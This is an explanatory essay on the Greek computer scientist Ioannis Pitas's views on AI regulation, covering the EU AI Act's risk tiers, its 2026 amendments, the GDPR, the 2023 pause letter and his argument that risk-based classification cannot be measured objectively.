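# Ioannis Pitas on AI regulation and the EU AI Act

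## Who Ioannis Pitas is and which laws he discusses

Ioannis Pitas is a Greek computer scientist. He is a professor of informatics at the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki and chairs the International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA), a European network for doctoral teaching in AI. He thinks that governments must regulate AI and that the European Union was right to act first. But he thinks the EU's general AI law, the AI Act, has a weak foundation because it sorts AI systems by risk, which he believes nobody can measure objectively. He also thinks the EU's older law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), hinders European research and industry.

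He is an engineer, not a lawyer, and his public remarks on these laws are short. He made them in a lecture, two opinion pieces and two press interviews, without going through either law article by article.

### His work and his posts

Pitas directs the Artificial Intelligence and Information Analysis laboratory in Thessaloniki. He works on machine learning and computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. In an interview with the Greek newspaper To Vima, he said the laboratory is strongest in autonomous systems, especially drones for natural disasters, and that its work on fire detection and flood assessment is the most advanced. According to the newspaper, he leads several European programmes, and the website Research.com ranked him first in Greece in informatics in 2022.

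Work of this kind needs a lot of data. In *Social Impact of AI Science and Engineering*, a set of lecture slides from December 2022, Pitas described supervised machine learning as learning a function y = f(x; θ) from labelled pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). For a fire detector, x would be an image, y the label "fire" or "no fire", and θ the numbers that training adjusts until the function gives the right labels. A drone collecting images of a flooded town also films residents and number plates, and footage in which a person is identifiable counts as personal data under the GDPR. Pitas has complained about data collection at universities in general, without mentioning drones, so it is an inference that his complaint applies to his own laboratory's work. If it does, he knows the difficulty at first hand and would also gain from looser rules.

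He also has a role in Greek policy. In 2024 the Greek news agency ANA-MPA introduced him as a member of the "National Committee" for AI. The local news site e-ptolemeos called it the High-Level Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence, though the Prime Minister's founding decision, *Σύσταση, συγκρότηση και λειτουργία Συμβουλευτικής Επιτροπής για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, omits "High-Level". Kyriakos Mitsotakis's press office announced the committee on 19 October 2023, according to Greek Reporter (2023), and the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* dates its establishment to November 2023. Greek City Times listed Pitas as a member of the committee, chaired by Constantinos Daskalakis of MIT.

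The committee's main product is a national strategy report, *A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation* (Daskalakis, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2024). According to the OECD's summary, the report's first objective is for Greece to become a model nation in data collection and governance, along with AI readiness and strategy. That would fit Pitas's complaint about data well, but it is the committee's aim and not evidence of his own views.

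### His statements in date order

- 2022: the book *Artificial Intelligence Science and Society*, in four parts, on AI and information technology, the human mind, society, and the environment.
- December 2022: the lecture slides, in which Pitas wrote that states had intervened in social media too late and too slowly, and that the EU had pioneered regulation there.
- Spring 2023: an article for the technology site EM360Tech, in which Pitas answered the open letter that called for a six-month pause in large AI experiments.
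- 8 May 2023: a Euronews essay by Pitas, in *Artificial intelligence is not the new Tower of Babel*, for regulation and against both a pause and "technophobia".
- Spring 2024: remarks to ANA-MPA on the AI Act, which Parianos Typos, a local Greek outlet, republished.
- Spring 2025: the interview with To Vima, on Greek and European AI policy.

The last two dates are inferred from the contents. The news agency's article describes the European Parliament's vote on the AI Act as past and the member states' vote in the Council as still to come, so it dates from between 13 March and 21 May 2024. In the To Vima interview, Pitas discusses the Chinese model DeepSeek as a recent sensation, and the interviewer brings up the EU's €200 billion investment plan, the American figure of $500 billion and the Commission's goal of an "AI continent", all of which were news in the first months of 2025.

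The dates of his remarks matter because the AI Act was still a proposal under negotiation in 2022 and 2023. Only his remarks from 2024 and 2025 concern the text that Parliament adopted, and none of the six takes account of the 2026 amendments. His tone on the GDPR also changes. His 2022 slides list it with the AI Act among the rules with which the EU led the way, but in 2024 it is his example of overregulation. He may have changed his mind, or he may have always approved of its purpose but disliked the burden it imposes. He told To Vima that both laws were well intended but need adjusting, which fits the second explanation a little better.

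### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state. Most of its duties fall on providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market under their own name, and some fall on deployers, the organisations that use it. Lilian Mitrou, a professor of data protection law at the University of the Aegean, explained whom the Act covers in the article that Parianos Typos republished. It covers a provider outside the EU that offers a system in the EU, or whose system's output alone is used there. It does not cover research projects until someone wants to bring the result to market. The AI Act is therefore much less of a concern for a university laboratory like Pitas's than the GDPR, which has no such general exemption for research.

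The Act grades its duties by the harm an AI system could do. Lawyers usually describe four tiers.

The AI Act's top risk category is prohibited practices. These include social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in unrelated settings. The Act also bans scraping images indiscriminately from the internet to build face-recognition databases, and it bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety uses.

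High-risk systems, the next tier down, are legal but carry the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes ranking job applicants. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside safety assessment. Classification depends largely on the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies, so the same ranking software sold to sort holiday photographs would not be high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make sure that the system is accurate and secure and that a human can oversee it.

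A third tier carries only transparency duties. A company that offers a chatbot must tell people they are dealing with a machine, and providers of image or text generators must mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect. The Act places almost no requirements on other systems, such as spam filters, although other laws such as the GDPR still apply. The tiers can overlap, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants would carry both high-risk and transparency duties.

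General-purpose AI models fit badly into this scheme because they have no single intended purpose to classify. A large language model, for example, can write poems or screen job applications. The Act has separate rules for such models. Their providers must document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models have further duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that these providers must tell it when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the risks. Most of the companies concerned have signed a code of practice for doing so.

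National authorities enforce most of the Act, and each country chooses its own. Mitrou expected this to cause problems, because some countries would choose their data protection authority and others a different body, and each would apply the law in its own way. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The amendments of July 2026 clarified and widened its role, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports. The Office can now also fine operators of the AI systems it supervises, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

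A company that engages in a prohibited practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower figure in each case.

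### What applies in December 2026

Legislators staggered the Act's start over three years, then moved the dates shortly before its largest part was due to apply. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, attributed the need for changes to member states' delays in naming their authorities and to delays in the technical standards for how companies can meet the high-risk duties. The part on AI became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for job-screening software and the other listed uses were due to apply.

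The table compares the original dates with the current ones, which come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, AI literacy, first prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, but generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
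| Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | none (new in 2026) | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox per country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, the prohibitions, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models all apply, and authorities can enforce them. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Pitas's prediction that companies will contest their classification in court is about this tier, so it has not been tested yet.

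The delay will also have effects after these dates, because a high-risk system that is on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

The Omnibus also changed some of the Act's substance. It softened the duty to train staff in AI, so companies must now support AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. It also narrowed the term "safety component", which is one of the criteria for placing a system in the high-risk tier. A component now counts only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, which excludes software that merely makes a product more convenient or efficient. The European Union justified the narrower definition by the Act's "risk-based approach",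 a principle that legislators kept and to which Pitas objects.

Greece adopted its own law for applying the Act in July 2026. A news analysis in Τα Νέα, *Η Ελλάδα απέναντι στην πρόκληση του AI Act* (28 July 2026), called it one of the most important institutional measures in Greek digital governance in recent years. Public debate had focused on the new obligations, but the newspaper considered the regulatory sandboxes just as important. In these schemes, a company can develop and test an AI system under an authority's supervision and guidance before selling it. Sandboxes could help the Greek AI companies that Pitas would like to see building products for the international market.

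### The GDPR in brief

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and covers far more than AI. Personal data means any information about a person who is identified or could be, so a face in a video can qualify, as can a name. Anyone who collects, stores or analyses such data needs one of six legal bases. The best known is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and which the person can withdraw at any time. A public university may instead be able to rely on its task in the public interest, and a company on its legitimate interests, provided that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh those interests. Stricter rules protect special categories of data, including data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions and religion, and biometric data used to identify someone. Processing these is forbidden unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or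 scientific research with a basis in law and proper safeguards. The health records that Pitas would like Europe to use fall into these special categories.

The AI Act and the GDPR both apply when developers test an AI system for discrimination, since they can hardly check whether it treats ethnic groups differently without data on ethnic origin. The AI Act at first allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, for this purpose, under strict conditions. A 2026 regulation extended the permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, where the processing is strictly necessary. The regulation also amends EU laws on aviation and machinery but not the GDPR, for which the Commission proposed changes in a separate bill.

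## Why he wants AI regulated but not paused

Pitas bases his case for regulating AI mainly on what happened with social media. He argues that governments left the platforms unregulated for too long and could do the same with AI. He wants rules for how people use AI, but he opposed the 2023 proposal to pause the training of the largest models.

### The lesson he draws from social media

The argument first appears in his lecture slides of December 2022. Pitas wrote there that laws and good practice govern the press, while social media companies set their own rules. He said the platforms rank posts by popularity to keep people engaged and increase advertising profits. He argued that polarising posts and hate speech spread widely because they attract a lot of engagement, and that a small militant minority can hijack the platform. He also wrote that a constant stream of information leaves users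 unsettled, suspicious of anything new and receptive to conspiracy theories, which he called "Generalized OnLine Affect and Cognition" disorder. It is not a recognised diagnosis, and he admitted that only partial studies existed.

In the 2024 remarks that Parianos Typos republished, Pitas said AI legislation was urgently needed and gave social media as his example of the dangers of too little regulation. He was more emphatic in 2025, when he told To Vima that failing to regulate the platforms promptly had had a "catastrophic impact", especially on young people and vulnerable groups. He thought the American policy of not regulating AI could be dangerous for the same reason.

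The comparison is good evidence for one claim, that late rules are hard to enforce. Greece will ban children under 15 from social media on 1 January 2027. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, so a Greek born that year will have turned 20. According to the Greek Ministry of Digital Governance's *QnA σχετικά με την απαγόρευση της χρήσης Μέσων Κοινωνικής Δικτύωσης από ανήλικους* (2026), the platforms will have to install reliable age checks and three Greek authorities will monitor them. The Greek authorities must then refer suspected breaches to the country where the platform is based, or to the European Commission. These rules have to change services that many families have used for years.

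It is less clear that earlier regulation would have prevented the harm. Researchers still disagree about how much social media damages teenagers' mental health, and Pitas cites no studies in either interview. Legislators in 2006 would also have had to guess which feature of the platforms would cause trouble, and might have regulated the wrong one.

The comparison also fits some kinds of AI better than others. The feeds that Pitas criticised already ran on machine learning, and he called them "AI-powered Social Engineering" gone bad. The comparison therefore applies almost literally to recommendation systems and consumer chatbots. It has little bearing on a drone that looks for forest fires, because such a drone has no advertising income or teenage users.

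### Deception at a distance

In a May 2023 Euronews essay, Pitas wrote that the biggest current threat from AI is its ability to "remotely deceive" too many citizens who have little or average education, or little capacity to investigate what they are told. He thought this could be extremely dangerous to democracy. He also expected criminals to use language models, and called cheating in university exams a rather benign example.

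Distance matters because a swindler used to need time with each victim. A language model can write to thousands of people at once, and social networks can deliver the messages. Pitas did not make this argument explicitly in the essay, but his slides contain most of it. He had noted there that five or six steps connect any two people online, and that repeated messages reinforce each other. He had also written that even professionals find deepfakes hard to detect. If so, better education, one of his main remedies, will protect people less than he hopes.

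Pitas opened the essay with a parable about the masons of "AIcity", who build houses, then high-rises, then skyscrapers, always by scaling up the same techniques. Cracks appear, and no mason can explain why the towers work so well. The owners wonder who would compensate the victims of a collapse, and the city government is too busy to deal with any of it. He thought large language models were in the same situation, since nobody knows why they work so well or whether they have a limit.

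Pitas wanted scientists to understand AI better and develop it faster while governments regulated its use. The parable could easily support a pause instead, because a builder who found unexplained cracks would normally stop adding floors. But in Pitas's view, AI is humanity's response to an ever more complex world, and without it we may face a "catastrophic social implosion". He gave no evidence for that danger. Even if it is real, a six-month pause in training new models would have left every existing system running.

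### His reply to the pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for an immediate pause of at least six months in the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported more than 1,100 signatories early on, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. A year later, Anthony Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) put the number above 30,000.

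Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, described the signatories' worry as an "out-of-control and unregulated race" to develop and deploy ever more powerful systems. The signatories argued that not even the developers could understand or reliably control these systems. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a pause if the companies would not agree to one. They also feared that machines would flood the public with propaganda, and thought that unelected technology leaders should not decide such matters. Pitas agreed with much of this but opposed a pause.

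In his reply for EM360Tech, Pitas accepted that the letter reflected genuine concerns about social risks, but he also saw financial concerns behind it, such as the fear of expensive lawsuits. He called a pause "impractical for geopolitical reasons" without elaborating. Presumably he meant that laboratories in China would have carried on while American ones waited. This is his best argument, because the signatories had no agreed way to check what was happening in other countries. The same problem weakens his own proposal for a register under international law, which would need the consent of the same governments. Registering a system is, however, a much smaller sacrifice than not training it.

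Pitas also expected few benefits from a pause on training that left deployment alone. That is right for the threat he ranked first, because a model can deceive people only once someone uses it, and GPT-4 was already on the market. But some dangers arise before deployment. Thieves can copy a model from a company's servers, employees can misuse it internally, and developers cannot be sure what a model can do until they have trained it. The AI Act partly accounts for this by requiring developers of the most powerful models to notify the Commission while they are still working on them.

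Pitas also objected to the letter's "melodramatic tone", which he thought could increase technophobia, though his own warnings of social implosion and "AI bombs" were not much calmer. In the Euronews essay, he could recall only one historical parallel, the scientists who criticised nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and he thought humanity had dealt with their concerns rather well. It did so partly through a pause in testing, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed tests in 1961, but in 1963 all three agreed to ban them everywhere except underground. Rivals can evidently agree to restrict a technology's development as well as its use, though not reliably.

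The institute has since called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The Decoder lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. As of December 2026, there is no such ban, and companies are still training more powerful models, as they did after the 2023 letter.

### The AI system register

Pitas made several proposals of his own. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI became law almost as he described it, and the register he proposed became law in a much smaller form. Parliaments have a say over how AI is used but little say over AI research. The AI Act does not include compulsory licensing or measures against monopolies.

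In 2023 Pitas wanted international law to require AI systems to be listed in an "AI system register". A year later, according to Parianos Typos, he singled out the Act's repository of AI systems as an important provision and said that AIDA had proposed one long before. He did not claim that the EU took the idea from AIDA. The EU probably did not need to, since Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* begins its timeline with the Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021, and the symposium to which Pitas traces several of his proposals took place that September.

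The EU's repository is a database for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Under Article 49 of the Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must register itself and the software there before putting the software on the market. A public authority that uses a high-risk system must register that use, but a private employer does not have to. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. Under Article 71, the public can search most of the EU database, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see.

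The database leaves out most AI. Ordinary chatbots and image generators do not need an entry, so it omits many of the systems best suited to the mass deception Pitas fears.

The Digital Omnibus nearly made the database smaller still. A provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the list of high-risk uses, for example because the software only finds duplicate job applications. The Commission wanted to end the duty to register such systems. Parliament and the Council restored it, as the law firm A&O Shearman reported in June 2026, but they removed two items from the form, the provider's summary of why it considers the system not high-risk and the list of countries where the system is available. Providers must still document their reasoning, and authorities can ask to see it, but the public can no longer read a summary in the database.

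It is unclear whether companies must register high-risk systems yet. The Omnibus postponed the rules that define these systems until December 2027 at the earliest but did not postpone the registration duty in Article 49, so Digital Policy Alert records that duty as formally applicable since 2 August 2026. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* reports that registration appears to have been delayed to the second half of 2027. In practice, companies can hardly register high-risk systems properly before the rules that define them apply.

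A single entry takes a company little work, since the form mostly covers contact details and the system's purpose and status. Registering all AI systems would be much harder, because the Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include spam filters, film recommendations and fire detectors like those from Pitas's laboratory. Companies would have to update entries as they changed their software, and officials would have to find the dangerous systems among a huge number of harmless ones. Criminals would not register their systems. Pitas did not say which systems, if any, he would exempt.

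### Telling people that they face an AI

Pitas also wanted AI systems to notify people when they are talking with an AI or using its results. Article 50 of the Act, which requires notices on chatbots and marks on generated images and text, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* states that people must also know when they are dealing with an AI agent or an avatar, and that those who publish deepfakes must disclose them. The Commission justifies these duties by citing the risks of manipulation at scale, fraud and impersonation, which is close to Pitas's reasoning.

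His version is a little broader than the Act's, which makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Pitas was worried about people who are none of these things, and a chatbot that a careful reader would recognise may still fool them. The Act also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

Putting a notice on a chatbot costs almost nothing. Marking images and text is harder, because the marks have to survive copying and editing. The larger problem is that only honest companies will comply. A label helps someone who might mistake a bank's chatbot for a clerk, but it does little for the victim of a fraudster who has removed it.

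### Openness and compulsory licences

In 2023 Pitas argued that "advanced key AI system technologies should become open", with substantial compensation for companies that lost profits. He suggested doing this through patents and compulsory licences, under which a government requires patent holders to let others use their inventions in return for payment.

The AI Act does not do this. Developers of general-purpose models must provide the documentation it requires but may otherwise keep their models secret. Once the high-risk duties apply, suppliers to makers of high-risk systems will have to sign written agreements on the information and help they will provide. The Act favours openness in a small way here, because A&O Shearman notes an exemption for suppliers who publish their tools or components under a free and open-source licence, though it does not cover general-purpose models.

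Patent licences would give access to little of a large language model. Most of its value lies in its weights, the numbers set during training, and in technical know-how, and companies usually keep both as trade secrets. A government would have to order companies to disclose these secrets and then estimate their lost profits. Compensation would be highest for the most successful models, and Pitas did not say who should pay it.

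Openness would let outside researchers examine the models. In the EM360Tech article, Pitas blamed the poor understanding of AI partly on lack of access to technical details and partly on the systems' immense complexity. Openness would solve the access problem, but complex models would still be hard to understand. It could also make deception easier, because anyone who has a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Pitas ranked deception first among the threats but did not discuss this conflict.

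### Parliaments and monopolies

Pitas wanted elected parliaments and governments to have "the first word" on AI research with far-reaching social effects, ahead of companies and individual scientists. The AI Act gives them that for many uses of AI. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that members adopted the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. If the Commission amends certain parts of the Act, such as the list of high-risk uses, either Parliament or the Council can block the change. But companies still decide which models to train, and the Act largely exempts research.

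Giving parliaments more power would slow regulation. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the duties for job-screening software will not apply until more than six years later. Pitas criticised this kind of delay with social media. If parliaments decided first about research, they could also vote for the pause that he opposed.

In the 2022 slides, Pitas listed "Antimonopoly practices" and "Monopoly break ups" under the question of how democracy can defend itself. The lecture was about social media, so it is an inference that he would apply this to AI companies too. The AI Act leaves monopolies to competition law and to the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms. The Digital Markets Act lets the Commission order a company that systematically breaks the rules to sell part of its business. The AI Act does reduce the burden on smaller competitors, and the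 Omnibus extended simpler documentation and lower maximum fines to companies just above the size limit for small and medium-sized firms.

Breaking up a large AI company would probably take years of litigation, and it could start a trade dispute because most of the largest are American. In 2023 Pitas proposed compensating "AI technology champions" for lost profits. He did not explain when a government should pay a dominant company and when it should break the company up.

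## His objection that risk cannot be measured

Pitas made his main argument against the AI Act twice, in a few sentences each time: in the 2024 remarks that Parianos Typos republished and in his 2025 interview with To Vima. Put together, it has five steps:

1. The AI Act sets a company's duties by the risk of using its AI system.
2. Nobody can define that risk in an objective and measurable way, least of all without data.
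3. The same system can have harmful and harmless uses.
4. Companies can therefore contest any high-risk classification in court.
5. If the European Commission loses even one such case, the AI Act will collapse.

The last step dates from 2025, when Pitas thought a single defeat would be enough to disable the Act. A year earlier, he had said only that it would be catastrophic if such challenges disabled it, without saying how easily that could happen.

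### What risk means in the Act

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Engineers often multiply the two, but the Act prescribes no formula.

Pitas is right that risk in this sense is hard to measure. Suppose a delivery robot breaks someone's leg once in 100,000 trips, and a hiring program unfairly rejects one applicant in 50. Researchers could estimate both probabilities with enough data, though a new product may have no record of harm. But there is no common unit for the severity of a broken leg and an unfair rejection. Fundamental rights make the comparison even harder, because discrimination is unlawful whether it affects one person or thousands, and an average across the population can hide a grave wrong to one person.

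However, nobody has to calculate this risk to classify a system. The provider mostly has to check whether the system's use is on a list.

### Job candidates and dating partners

In 2025, Pitas gave the example of two recommendation systems, one that evaluates job candidates and one that suggests partners in a dating app. He correctly said that the Act classifies only the first as high-risk.

The provider of the hiring system compares the system's intended purpose with the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, from biometrics to elections. The intended purpose is the use described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), it is "the only relevant determinant" at this step. Annex III lists recruitment and selection, so the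 hiring system is provisionally high-risk, even if a person makes the final decision.

The provider can then try to use the exemption in Article 6(3). It applies if the system does at least one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
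- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.

The provider assesses this itself. It does not have to show separately that the system is safe, because the European Commission treats the four conditions as the complete test.

A system that ranks applicants meets none of the conditions for the exemption. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classifies a tool that names the "top 5 candidates" as high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. The tool would almost certainly also be ruled out for profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. A listed system that does this can never use the exemption. Software that checks past hiring decisions for inconsistencies could qualify, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters personally.

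The dating app's provider can stop much earlier because dating is not on the list. The app may profile its users in far more detail than the hiring system does, but profiling matters only for listed uses. The answer would change if the app also inferred users' emotions from their faces, since emotion recognition is listed under biometrics.

So two lawyers would probably classify both systems the same way, without measuring anything. In that sense the classification is not subjective. Putting hiring on the list and leaving dating off was a value judgement, though legislators had reasons for it. A rejected applicant loses income, and employers may not discriminate by sex or ethnic origin, whereas people are free to choose a partner on almost any grounds.

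Some of the Commission's other examples are closer to the boundary between high-risk and not. A program that ranks vacancies is not high-risk when a job seeker runs it himself, but it is when an employment agency uses it to suggest vacancies to job seekers. A platform that ranks self-employed workers, such as plumbers, for householders is also high-risk. It resembles a dating app, but the people it ranks depend on it for their living.

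### The image generator

In 2024, Pitas gave the example of a system that can produce both digital art and fake images for political disinformation. He concluded that any high-risk label could be contested.

Under the test of intended purpose, an image generator sold to artists does not become high-risk when someone uses it to fake a photograph of a politician. Such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, even if the provider could have foreseen it. But if another company adapts the generator to persuade voters and sells it for that purpose, that company takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system.

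Even political use is often not high-risk. Annex III covers systems intended to influence an election or people's voting behaviour, and the European Commission says this includes a chatbot that argues for a candidate. The Commission excludes a generator that drafts campaign material for a party to review and distribute, because voters are not directly exposed to its output. Foreign manipulation of elections falls mainly under other EU laws, including those on political advertising and online platforms. The example therefore shows a different weakness from the one Pitas had in mind. The high-risk rules barely cover the mass deception he fears most, so the main protection against it is the duty to mark artificial images.

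His point about multiple uses is stronger for systems that companies sell for almost any purpose. The European Commission's draft guidelines would treat such a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that providers may find it hard to avoid the high-risk label.

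Companies can, however, dispute what falls within a system's intended purpose. A foreseeable misuse is outside it, but a foreseeable high-risk use may fall inside it if the provider has advertised too broadly. Courts will have to distinguish the two, and they may not follow the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), it extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

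### The judgement behind the list

Pitas's complaint about missing data applies best to how legislators drew up the list. When the Commission proposed the Act, it acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the Council then added uses of their own with little explanation, so the list is partly a political compromise. Article 7 sets out criteria for changing the list, including a system's likely benefits and possible harms, but legislators never showed how they had applied such criteria to the original entries.

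Fereniki Panagopoulou, a constitutional lawyer at Panteion University in Athens, also dislikes the list. She was a member of the same national AI committee as Pitas in 2024 and spoke to the news agency for the same article. Unlike Pitas, who worried that companies would escape the high-risk label in court, she worried that dangerous systems would never receive it, because it is extremely difficult to name in advance every use that could seriously violate people's rights.

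Panagopoulou (2025) gave examples a year later in *The European Regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, which points out that Annex III covers systems that sort emergency calls or emergency patients but not ordinary healthcare. A family doctor could use an AI system to decide which patients get the first appointments, and the system could systematically put women or ethnic minorities last without being high-risk. The same goes for a system that unfairly keeps minority children out of a leisure centre. The doctor's software might still come under the high-risk rules as a medical device if it judged how urgent each patient's symptoms were. The leisure centre is the better example because only general laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, would apply to it.

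Panagopoulou would prefer to classify systems by principles rather than by a list. Principles would cover more of the dangerous systems, but someone would have to assess the danger of each one, and Pitas says nobody can do that objectively. A fixed list avoids much of that problem but leaves gaps. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses within the existing areas, so it can close some of the gaps once it notices them.

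The exemption leaves room for judgement too. Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) predicted that companies would fight hard to broaden terms such as "preparatory task", and noted that people tend to defer to a machine even when its role is formally minor. The European Commission has since tried to narrow the term so that it can cover software that gives an official the relevant legal provisions, but not software that recommends a decision on the case. Most lawsuits will probably be about distinctions like this one rather than whether risk can be measured.

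### A threshold that can be measured

The Act does contain one precise threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is separate from the high-risk category but is a useful test of what Pitas is asking for.

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. With half as many parameters it needs 6 × 10²⁴ and falls below.

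Anyone with the training records can check this, but the answer is a weak indicator of danger. A smaller model could be more capable than a larger one if it had better training data, and it could do more harm if criminals had access to it. As training methods improve, developers can also get more capability out of the same number of operations. Verfassungsblog criticised legislators for looking at technical specifications instead of social impact.

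A good argument for the threshold is still that developers can estimate the number before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception. These corrections all depend on judgement. Pitas did not mention the threshold in either interview, but it is an example of how a measurable criterion can still be a poor measure of risk.

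### What a lost case would do

Companies can contest a high-risk classification in court, as they can almost any official decision that binds them, so the possibility of a challenge does not by itself make the Act fragile. The consequences of losing depend on the kind of case, and Pitas did not distinguish between the different kinds.

The most likely case is a dispute over one system. Suppose an authority says that a company's software ranks job applicants, and the company replies that it only sorts their files. If the company wins, its software is not high-risk and the Act remains in force. The losing side would usually be a national authority, but it could be the Commission if its AI Office supervises the system. The national court might first ask the EU's Court of Justice what the Act means by "preparatory task". A broad definition could exempt many similar products across the EU from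 the high-risk rules, which would weaken the Act but leave it in force.

An action for annulment directly challenges an EU law, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial activities* explains. Companies have about two months after publication to bring one, so the deadline for the original Act passed in autumn 2024. They must also show that the law concerns them directly and individually, which is very difficult when it applies to a whole industry. Courthouse News reported that the court dismissed the steel producer Arcelor's challenge to the EU's emissions trading directive because the directive did not target the company directly.

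A company can still challenge the Act indirectly by arguing, in a dispute before a national court, that the rule applied to it is invalid. The national court can then refer that question to the Court of Justice. Pitas's prediction could come true this way. In 2014 the Court struck down the EU's entire Data Retention Directive after references from Ireland and Austria, because the directive interfered too much with privacy. But if the fault lay in a single entry in Annex III, the Court could probably remove that entry and leave the rest.

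The known cases so far are about what the Act means. In November 2024 a court in Sofia referred a dispute between a telecoms company and a customer who had not paid his bills to the EU's Court of Justice. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025) reports that the customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees came under Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. The court asked 17 questions, some about consumer law. A second Bulgarian case arose from an insurance dispute. According to a summary by PAI, an online database of AI rules, the court wants to know whether software used in expert reports is a high-risk system.

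Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote that to the best of his knowledge these were the first cases before any EU court to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. He thought neither could succeed under Article 86 yet. The second is close to the kind of dispute Pitas expected, but a ruling that the software is not high-risk would leave the Act intact.

### Unequal treatment

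A maker of hiring software could turn Pitas's dating example into a legal argument. It would say that its product and a dating app both profile and rank people, but that the EU has burdened only the hiring software. EU law requires equal treatment of comparable situations unless there is an objective justification for the difference. This is a better argument than the claim that risk is subjective, because a court can invalidate a law for breaching equal treatment.

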